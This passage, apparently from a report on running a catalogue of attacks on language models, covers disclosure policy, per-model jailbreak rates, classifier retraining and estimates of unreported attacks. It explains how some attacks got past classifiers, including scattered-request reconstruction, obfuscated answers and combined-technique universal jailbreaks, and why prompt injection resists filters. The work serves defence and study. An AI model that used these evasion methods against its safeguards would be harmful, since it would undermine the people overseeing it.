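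Vetted access lets chosen outsiders see everything. MLCommons reserves its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attack code, which is useful but less independent than a review by someone unconnected to the project. Because the maintainer chooses the reviewers, at least one should have no financial tie to the catalogue or the developers it covers, and should be free to publish conclusions without revealing prompts.

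Wider access also makes a leak more likely. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of leaking material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five reviewers and 39% with fifty (1 − 0.99^50). Most reviewers need only a few entries, and giving them only those limits the damage from a leak.

Delaying release still lets the public check the findings eventually, but a hosted model may have changed or disappeared by the time outsiders can test it. A fixed delay is also risky because some attacks keep working on newer models. It is safer to release a dangerous prompt only after it has failed repeatedly on the main current models, and to review each withheld prompt every six months so that none stays secret permanently through neglect. MLCommons treats every publication decision as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result.

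A maintainer can also publish a test's method and keep its items private. MLCommons built its jailbreak test on its safety benchmark, AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. Outsiders can judge the style and difficulty of the practice prompts, but have to trust that the official ones are similar. If the tested model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every private prompt and could save it. The maintainer should regularly replace some items and can publish the less dangerous old ones, so that outsiders can at least check past tests.

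### How much to publish about each model

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private, but it publishes far more detailed results than MLCommons does. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gets attacks from public competitions. It has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Its chemical and biological misuse tests cover 54 models and give each one's chance of failing within a single attempt. In November 2026 it reported these rates:

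| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each system, but it publishes results for each type of harm only as averages across all eight systems. For weapons capable of mass casualties, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than those averages, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and the need for specialist knowledge is one of the main obstacles for attackers.

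MLCommons is withholding the other figures because they are not yet accurate enough. Child-safety experts told it that results for each system on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. A member organisation suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error. MLCommons adopted that condition but could not yet meet it, partly because its judge still makes too many mistakes and partly because it had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm. If a system failed on 3 of 24 prompts, its true failure rate could be from about 4% to 31%, even with a perfect judge.

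Gray Swan's approach is more useful to customers and puts more pressure on developers, but attackers can use its table to choose which model to try first. That saves them some time, but less than a working prompt would, since anyone with a prompt can try it on several models in minutes. A maintainer should normally publish a rate for each model with a margin of error. An exception is reasonable when one model is far weaker than the rest and its developer has agreed to a short deadline for fixing it.

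### Access to each field

The table below applies once any embargo has ended. It doesn't cover the most dangerous attacks, for which even the class may need to stay private. Vetted readers include affected developers and approved researchers. Internal fields are for the catalogue's own staff. If staff can't agree on a field's level, they should start with the stricter one, because they can relax it later but can't take back what they have published.

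| Field | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, class and status | Public | Other developers can recognise a repeat and see whether it still works |
| Technique | Public if already well known, otherwise vetted | A good description of a new technique may be enough to rebuild the attack |
| System, version and test dates | Public | Users can tell whether the entry concerns them |
| Model settings, tools and permissions | Public | Customers can compare the test with their own set-up |
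| Successes, attempts and control results | Public | They put pressure on developers and give attackers little practical help |
| Severity rating and reasons | Public, without operational details | Outsiders can challenge the rating |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rate | Public | Readers can decide how far to trust the success rate |
| The judge's prompts and thresholds | Vetted | A developer could tune answers to satisfy a published judge, so reviewers should not share these with developers |
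| Available protections | Public | Users can apply them |
| How a filter detects the attack | Vetted | Attackers could use the details to avoid the filter |
| Exact prompt or hidden instruction | Vetted | Defenders need it to repeat the attack, but anyone could reuse it |
| Hash of the prompt | Public | Reviewers can later confirm that nobody changed the prompt |
| The model's answers | Vetted if harmless, otherwise internal | Reviewers may need to rescore them, but a harmful answer can be more dangerous than the prompt |
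| Variants kept for future tests | Internal | Developers could train on them, which would spoil the test |
| Reporter's identity | Internal, unless the reporter wants credit | Exposure could discourage people from reporting |

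## Whether fixing recorded attacks stops the next ones

A developer that receives the full prompt behind an entry can block that exact input, train a safeguard on many variants of it, or change the product so that the whole class of attack does less damage. These responses should protect against different ranges of future attacks:

| Response | What it should stop | What it should miss |
|---|---|---|
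| Block the exact input | The same prompt and close copies | The same trick in other words |
| Train a safeguard on variants | Most attacks that use the same technique, and some close relatives | Attacks that work by a different mechanism |
| Change the product | Harm that depends on something the product can no longer do, even from unrecorded attacks | Harm that the product can still do |

Blocking the exact input is quick, and it makes sense when thousands of people are copying a prompt, but people who know the technique can write another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted published prompts instead of copying them. They expected developers to have patched the well-known wordings, but not the mechanisms behind them.

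### Learning from one example

In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a developer could get from a single example of each attack. No defence had proved completely resistant to jailbreaks, so they proposed that developers watch for new ones and adapt quickly. Their most successful method had three steps:

1. Take one successful example of each jailbreak strategy.
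2. Have a language model summarise the strategy and write about 1,000 new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. Retrain an input classifier, a model that screens prompts before the main model reads them, on those variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. Then adjust its threshold so that it refuses about as many prompts as before.

The test covered six attack strategies and three main models. When attacks used the same strategies for new requests, their success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. When the strategies were altered, for example by using a different cipher from the one the classifier had learned from, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Reductions of that size would take an attack that had worked 60% of the time down to about 0.25% in its original form and 4% in its altered form.

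When the researchers retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 generated variants per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. They also had a model write text-matching rules, which worked well against the observed strategies but much less well against altered ones.

The altered attacks were still related to strategies the classifier had learned from, so the test provides little evidence about new classes of attack. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works might design attacks to evade it. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that defences that stop known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

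Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attacks. In their experiment, Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, though not in time to stop it. This delay may be acceptable if each answer does little harm and the attacker needs many of them. They think rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm.

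### How far training carries over

A commercial system gives better evidence about what happens when new attacks keep arriving. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates a small classifier that screens its customers' conversations. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples, and the system keeps those that the current classifier misclassifies or scores with low confidence, along with some easier ones. It trains a new classifier on these and on everything it kept from earlier rounds.

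An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the models generated poor samples.

Ming and colleagues measured the classifier after each of six rounds of training, so their results show whether fixing one threat helped with the next. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a classifier misses harmful material or blocks harmless material. A perfect score is 100. The table omits the first threat because no round came before it.

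| Threat | Original classifier | After training on earlier threats only | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| False claims that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Earlier fixes helped only a little. Five rounds of training on earlier attacks raised the score for mathematical symbols by 11 points, and one round on that technique raised it by another 28. Sangfor selected threats that its classifier had missed, which partly explains the low scores before training. The small gains from earlier rounds are still informative, because this selection did not prevent larger gains.

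Fixes carried over much better to other attacks that used the same technique. Ming and colleagues also tested three published attacks from other researchers that used the same jailbreak techniques as the training data. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on these, up from between 71 and 82 for the original.

A classifier can fail badly on attacks outside its training data. According to *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), LlamaGuard-8B, an older off-the-shelf classifier, caught 72% of plainly harmful prompts. When testers disguised harmful prompts with attacks it had not trained on, it caught 50% of those in a template, 20% of those in computer code and 12% of those in a text encoding.

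Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025). They trained a detector on all but one type of jailbreak, tested it on the missing type, and repeated this for five types. It caught every prompt of two types, but missed 4% of two others and 8% of appeals to the model's ethics, which were the least like the rest. However, most types in their collection closely resembled others in the training data, and many of the prompts discussed rules, ethics or OpenAI. A detector could recognise that language without having learned anything that would help it detect a jailbreak written in cipher.

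These results support using classes and techniques to predict which other attacks a fix will stop, if the categories reflect real similarities between attacks. After a fix, a maintainer should test the original prompt, variants the developer has not seen, and attacks from neighbouring techniques. The maintainer should also test harmless prompts of the same form. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After training on both kinds, it blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

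Some safeguards now collect their own examples of attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers and updates its records without human help. The system chooses datasets partly by popularity, which doesn't show that their labels are correct. If a popular dataset labelled harmless prompts as attacks, the system might start blocking ordinary users. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm new threats, partly because this makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data.

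### Changing what the safeguard can read

More training examples may not help if a safeguard lacks the information it needs to recognise an attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence in which one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the model's answer. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training data from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, and staff could update these rules as threats changed.

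*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past this defence. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to put together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so someone reading only the answer might see nothing wrong.

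Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the answer alongside the prompt. A classifier trained to read prompts worked in this role without special training. Paid testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one, about half the rate. Some of the improvement may have come from the new classifier being a larger model than the old answer classifier.

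The final version adds a low-compute check of the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious conversations to the classifier, which uses more compute. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. At the original system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version that had withstood the paid testers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

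A defence can still be useful if the attacks that get past it produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test under two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. But developers shouldn't rely on this effect. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found it disappears as models become more capable.

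### Known techniques in new combinations

A safeguard may stop each technique in a catalogue and still fail when an attacker combines several. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested combinations of 67 mostly public techniques on four leading models. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The harmful requests used in the test were about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of these areas.

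| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The results for Grok also show progress in only one area. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

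Testing a catalogue's entries one at a time could miss much of this danger. Of the 67 techniques, 27 don't carry a harmful request themselves but support another attack, for example through false claims of authority or follow-up questions. Such a technique might appear useless when tested alone with a plain request, so a maintainer might mark it as mitigated even though it makes other attacks much stronger.

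Testing every combination of techniques is impossible. Sixty-seven techniques form 2,211 pairs and 47,905 groups of three, and Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid variants once they include larger combinations and choices such as text format. A maintainer can test a sample by copying their procedure. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more. Only combinations that again worked at least half the time were tested on the full set of 72.

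Random samples of technique combinations are useful even though experts find more jailbreaks. For Grok and Gemini, random combinations succeeded most in nearly the same areas as the expert's. A maintainer could therefore run a random sample on every new model and assign experts to the areas where it succeeds. Each successful combination should have its own entry, linked to the techniques it uses.

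A model could still be vulnerable even if no attack in a sample succeeded, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the test "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the usual calculation for repeated tests, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million. The comparison also excluded attacks that change in response to the model's answers, and its automated scoring missed about 24% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels.

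### How long it takes to fix jailbreaks

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

The evidence favours Barton-Cooper and Gleave when the attack uses a single known technique. Peng and colleagues got large reductions from one example, and Sangfor usually updates its classifier within a day. Anthropic added a filter for one technique to Claude Fable 5 during the model's 18-day suspension. The phrase "a whole class" is somewhat optimistic, though, because altered versions of an attack still get through more often than familiar ones. A broad class may also contain techniques that need separate training.

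Google is closer to the truth about resistance to jailbreaks in general. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic had deployed its classifiers by May 2025, and OpenAI had deployed layered defences by July 2025. Davies also attributes gains in resistance to engineering investment. In his data, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance, so a developer can't rely on greater capability alone to prevent jailbreaks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently.

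But developers should still address known weaknesses while they work on the long-term problem. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found in July belonged to a known class with an existing defence, and that other developers were already using those defences. This applies to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google could add a filter for a reported technique soon after receiving examples, while continuing the slower work on the model and its other safeguards.

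An entry should record the temporary fix and the broader repair separately, with a date and test results for each. A developer that blocks one technique in a day deserves credit, but its customers also need to know whether related techniques still work.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Even years of work on filters may not completely fix prompt injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, the database attack NVIDIA also used as a comparison.

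Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a website's database command separate from a visitor's text. The database treats that text only as data, whatever it contains, so the fix works against attacks nobody has recorded. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s. It peaked around 2010 and is now rare because developers adopted better methods and safer defaults.

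A language model reads instructions and data as a single run of text. Developers can mark a stranger's email as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but the model has no mechanism that enforces the distinction every time.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. That judgement is about current language models, and a different design might change it. Until such a design exists, a maintainer should not mark prompt injection as fixed because a filter has stopped every recorded instance.

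#### Limiting what the model can do

Developers can still limit the damage by restricting a model's permissions in ordinary software. David C recommends a rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails an employee has no right to read the employee's inbox or send mail from the employee's account, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should not be able to do so either.

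Limits enforced by the software around the model protect against unrecorded attacks because they don't depend on recognising them. A new injection may cause the model to request the inbox, but the software will block the request. But the developer has to restrict every route by which data can leave. EchoLeak sent data out through a web address, so disabling Copilot's ability to send email would not have stopped it.

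Restrictions also make the product less useful. The assistant could summarise the stranger's email but not look up an earlier message and reply on its own. The developer could ask the user to approve each action, although people who see many requests may stop reading them. David C suggests that a product may not be a good use for a language model if it needs broad permissions and its owner can't accept the remaining risk.

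Limiting a model's permissions helps much less against jailbreaks where the answer itself is harmful, because a chatbot with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon. For those attacks, developers have to rely more on safeguards that recognise harmful requests and answers, or on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Permission limits can also help a maintainer discover new attacks. David C notes that attackers will probably need to refine an injection, so failed requests to use a tool may reveal an attack early. A developer that logs those requests can report the injection before it causes harm.

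The catalogue should record how often the model follows an injected instruction separately from how often harm results. Suppose an assistant tries to send private mail to an attacker in 24 of 60 tests, and the mail goes out each time. The developer then removes its permission to send mail while it reads messages from strangers. When the tests are repeated, the assistant still tries 24 times, but no mail goes out. An entry that recorded only how often mail went out would show a fall from 40% to zero, and a reader might think the model had become more resistant. If the developer later restored the permission, the attack would work as well as before.

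## Measuring how stable and how complete the catalogue is

A maintainer who has filed hundreds of attacks needs to know whether the categories still work and how much is missing. In May 2026, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to measure both in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit of 932 papers about attacks on language models.

### How the audit worked

The papers came from Promptfoo's database and date from 2023 to April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each one and listed every named attack that works while a model is in use, excluding attacks on its training. It also noted whether the paper presented the attack as its own invention. This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. The researchers merged the duplicates, partly by hand, leaving 2,521 distinct attacks.

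They sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, of which 430 describe types of attack and 77 describe methods of finding attacks, such as automated search. Only 401 leaves contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 for attacks they knew from elsewhere or thought possible. Gemini assigned 95% of the attacks to leaves, and simple name matching placed the rest.

The researchers also placed each leaf in a matrix of 24 cells. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety rules, hijacking a system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns are the layers of defence an attack can get around, such as input filters or the boundary between instructions and outside data.

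Experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's choices and judged 92% correct. Only 2 of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong main category. The result depends on how strict the reviewer is. When two experts independently checked 115 attacks, one accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other 72%, mostly because the second wanted a more specific leaf. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify the original 200 attacks.

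| Level | Number of categories | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between Gemini and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| Matrix cell | 24 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Target | 4 | Not given | 94.5% |

The two experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 for leaves and 0.84 for cells, where 1 is complete agreement. A maintainer could therefore report trends by cell or target with some confidence, but a change in the count for one leaf might come from a change of reviewer.

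Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks that an expert found in 13 of the papers. All nine were little known, so the audit probably undercounts new attacks.

### Three different novelty rates

The audit's novelty rate is the share of mentions in which a paper presents an attack as its own. It fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% a year later, then rose again, and the researchers describe it as stabilising at about 18%. The table leaves out early 2023, which had only three papers.

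| Period | Papers with attacks | Mentions | Presented as new | Novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% |
| January–April 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% |

The early fall does not show that researchers were running out of ideas, because most mentions are references to older attacks, and authors have more of these to cite as a field ages. The number of new attacks per paper fell less, from 1.6 in late 2023 to 1.2 a year later, and had risen to 1.4 by 2026. The total number of new attacks rose in every period, even though the last covers little more than three months.

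A maintainer needs a different figure, the share of newly reported attacks that fit no existing category. In the audit, 161 of the 2,521 distinct attacks, or 6.4%, fitted no leaf category. The researchers reviewed these and dropped them all, mostly because they were umbrella terms, attacks on training, or not attacks on language models. They considered about eight borderline, or 0.3% of the distinct attacks. Separately, 1,133 of the distinct attacks, or 45%, were new in the paper that reported them. The novelty rate for the same collection could therefore be 45%, 18% or almost zero, depending on the definition.

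The lowest figure is encouraging for anyone who wants lasting categories, but the test was easy because the researchers had shaped the taxonomy partly around these same papers. A harder test would be to build the taxonomy from papers published through 2024, freeze it, and then try to classify the attacks from 2025 and 2026.

The mix of attacks changed more than the categories did. The share of distinct attacks aimed at safety rules fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while the share that hijacked systems and tools grew from 5% to 16%. A maintainer who assigned staff according to the 2023 shares would have had too few people working on agents.

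### Catch-alls and duplicate names

Iyer and colleagues call a leaf a catch-all if it holds ten or more distinct attacks, and sixty leaves do. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, holds 126. Based on their figures, the sixty must hold at least 900 attacks in total, or 38% of those assigned to a leaf.

Catch-all categories can make a taxonomy look more stable than it is, because new kinds of attack fit into them without raising the novelty rate. The papers presented 40 of the 126 image attacks as new, but none needed a new leaf, because the existing one covers almost any altered image. Some of these attacks use optimisation to change pixels slightly, while others put readable text in the picture, and a defence against one kind may not work against the other.

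The researchers recommend splitting that leaf into four and plan similar splits for other large leaves. This wouldn't change their coverage results, since nearly all the new leaves would stay in the same cells of the matrix.

Duplicate names have the opposite effect and make a field look more inventive than it is. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Another attack, AutoDAN, has 11 names. A maintainer who failed to connect the names could list one technique as 29 entries, many of them apparently new.

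### What benchmarks leave out

The researchers used the matrix to check what three main public benchmarks test. HarmBench covers 18 methods of getting harmful answers, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection against models that use tools. Together they cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers two of those cells with only a few methods, and excluding those two cells lowers the total to 4. Three more benchmarks covered no additional cells.

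None of the six benchmarks tests for disruption of service. One published attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. The developer would have to pay for the extra computing, but a benchmark that only checks answers for harmful content would not detect the attack.

Coverage is much higher when counted by leaves instead of cells, because the covered cells contain about 80% of the leaves. The benchmarks cover most of what researchers have studied but few of the combinations of target and defence that an attacker might choose. The audit did not include private tests, so developers may be checking more than these benchmarks cover.

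A cell can also be empty because its attacks are filed elsewhere. The matrix has no leaf for extracting information through instructions in outside material, although EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both did this and two of the benchmarks test for it. The taxonomy puts nearly all attacks that use outside material under hijacking. A maintainer should check for this before treating an empty cell as a gap in knowledge.

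### Why papers are a poor sample of attacks

Researchers tend to publish new attacks, while a criminal can keep using an old one for as long as it works. Researchers also test standard methods for comparison, which is probably why Greedy Coordinate Gradient appears in 376 papers. That count is weak evidence of how often anyone uses the method against a real product.

The audit's papers are not a random sample of research. They are all in English and from one preprint server, and Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including them. Iyer and colleagues compared their collection with the references in an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. The taxonomy still included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited them. The list of techniques may therefore be fairly complete for published research,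 but the shares and trends are less reliable.

### Estimating what nobody has reported

A maintainer can estimate how much is missing from the catalogue's own reports. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of reports

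This works because a report removed at random would be new to the remaining catalogue only if no other report were of the same type. The share of reports whose type appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next report will be new.

Suppose a catalogue has 200 reports, and 160 of them contain a prompt that appears only once. The chance that the next report will contain a new prompt is then about 160/200, or 80%. If the same reports fall into 30 classes, and 10 of those classes have only one report each, the chance that the next report will belong to a new class is about 10/200, or 5%. By this measure, the list of classes may already cover most of what people report.

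A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many types exist in total:

total types ≈ types seen + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

If 10 of the 30 classes appear once and 5 appear twice, the Chao1 estimate is 30 + 10²/(2 × 5), or 40 classes, so about 10 are missing. Together, these would account for about 5% of future reports, or 0.5% each on average. A class that rare would have a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 reports. Chao1 is normally a lower bound, because there could be many more classes that are even rarer.

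#### How accurate the estimates are

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a result that puts the typical error of a Good–Turing estimate from 200 reports at less than about 7 percentage points. The general bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is a formal guarantee, but a much weaker one. For 200 reports, it limits the error to 36 points either way at 95% confidence. The maintainer would need about 10,000 reports to reduce that to 5 points.

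Filing mistakes also affect both estimates, because the formulas depend on a few rare classes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly files four reports of well-known classes as four new classes. The catalogue now has 34 classes, 14 of them seen once. The Good–Turing estimate rises only from 5% to 7%, but Chao1 rises from 40 classes to about 54. The audit's experts often disagreed about leaves, so a maintainer should apply these formulas only at a level where reviewers usually agree.

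The maintainer also has to keep duplicate reports. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that public bug archives usually have one entry per bug, no matter how many people encountered it. If a catalogue kept only one report of each class, every class would appear to have been seen only once, and the estimate would always be 100%.

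Copies of the same report cause the opposite problem. Suppose a jailbreak spreads on social media and 200 people send it in, doubling the catalogue from 200 reports to 400. There are still 10 classes seen once, so the estimate halves to 2.5% although nobody has learned anything about the missing classes. The maintainer should count independent discoveries and record copies separately.

A class with one report is in the catalogue but may have too few examples for a useful test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing idea to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. A maintainer could set the minimum at five, for instance, and publish how many classes fall below it.

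### From software testing to AI agents

Böhme brought these methods into software testing by comparing testers with ecologists. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest must estimate how many species the sample missed. A tester using a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs, must likewise estimate how many routes through the code those inputs missed. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each route to a species.

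In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on software that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 routes that only one input had taken, so the next input had about 7 chances in a million of finding a new route. After 24 hours that chance was below one in a million. By the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found 78% of the reachable routes after 12 hours and 98% after 24, so an engineer could reasonably stop it at that point.

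The estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch anything smaller than its mesh. If everyone who reports to a catalogue tests chatbots by typing in English, a low estimate does not apply to attacks hidden in audio.

The basic method also assumes that the chance of finding each type stays roughly the same. Many fuzzers break this assumption by learning from earlier inputs where to look next. The estimates still worked reasonably well in Böhme's 2018 tests of six programs. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that learn in this way. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

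*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to failures of AI agents. A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing the first time it looks low may have stopped on a day when it was low by chance. The paper's method avoids this mistake by giving an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

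The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions in which people used coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. At the start, the chance that a session would show a new kind of failure was about 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this chance had fallen below 10%. When an AI judge labelled most of the sessions, people had to check only 896, but the method needed 8,943 sessions in total. Few catalogues of attacks will get that many independent reports for one product, so most will have to publish a rough estimate without a certificate.

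### Why a low estimate guarantees nothing

The certificate from Li and colleagues assumes that the chance of a new failure never rises. This is reasonable when ordinary users keep bringing similar tasks, because every failure the developer records leaves fewer to discover. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance can change arbitrarily from one observation to the next, because past results could not then be used to predict future ones.

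Attackers can deliberately change which classes of failure they use. In the example with 200 reports, the 5% estimate applies to people who mostly use the 30 known classes. The more effectively the developer blocks those classes, the more reason attackers have to look for others, so the next 100 reports may come mainly from classes that were rare or unknown.

A new feature can have the same effect immediately. An email assistant that gains a calendar tool can receive hidden instructions through meeting invitations, an attack nobody could have reported before. After a change like this, the maintainer should start a new count and keep old and new reports separate until there is evidence that they are similar.

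The estimate also leaves out how much harm a new attack could do. A 5% chance of a new way to get help with a weapon is far more alarming than a 5% chance of another way to make a chatbot swear. Li and colleagues point out that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage.

The estimate is still useful as a warning. Suppose it is 5% in January, but 30 of the next 100 reports, all received by April, belong to classes that were not in the catalogue in January. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. More likely, the attackers, the product, or the mix of people sending reports has changed, and the maintainer should find out which before trusting any new estimate.

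### How stable the CWE Top 25 is

MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses shows how an older field changes. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the 2025 edition draws on 39,080 CVE records from a single year. The ranks below come from that list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and from MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025), which lists the weaknesses that narrowly missed a place. The last column counts flaws that attackers are known to have used.

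| Weakness | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 | Flaws known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a visitor's browser) | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery (making a user's browser send unwanted requests) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing authorisation | 9 | 4 | Not given here |
| Improper privilege management | 15 | 29 | 4 |

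The leading types are old and well known, and even the newcomers are familiar. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) names buffer overflows, a memory error that programmers have known about for decades, among the newcomers. SQL injection is still second, although developers have had a reliable fix for years. The list compares weaknesses with one another and doesn't measure what share of websites have them, so this ranking doesn't necessarily contradict David C's description of SQL injection as rare.

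The ranks are much less stable than the types. In 2024 MITRE changed its method, and its *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) reports that only three weaknesses kept their previous rank. A reader who didn't know about the change might have thought that software flaws themselves had suddenly changed. A maintainer who changes the method should recalculate at least one earlier year with the new one, so that readers can separate the effect of the method from real changes in the flaws.

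The last column of the table shows that records of flaws, like the research papers in the audit, are an imperfect guide to what attackers do. Cross-site request forgery ranks third with no flaws on the exploited list, while improper privilege management has four flaws on that list and fell out of the top 25.

CWE therefore gives some reason to hope that categories of AI failure can last, but the comparison is only partial. Its main types come from programming mistakes that people keep making in new software. Classes of attack on language models may last as long if the models keep processing instructions and data together, but a different design could make some classes obsolete.

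### Figures to publish

A maintainer should publish at least four figures every quarter, with the number of reports behind each.

| Figure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
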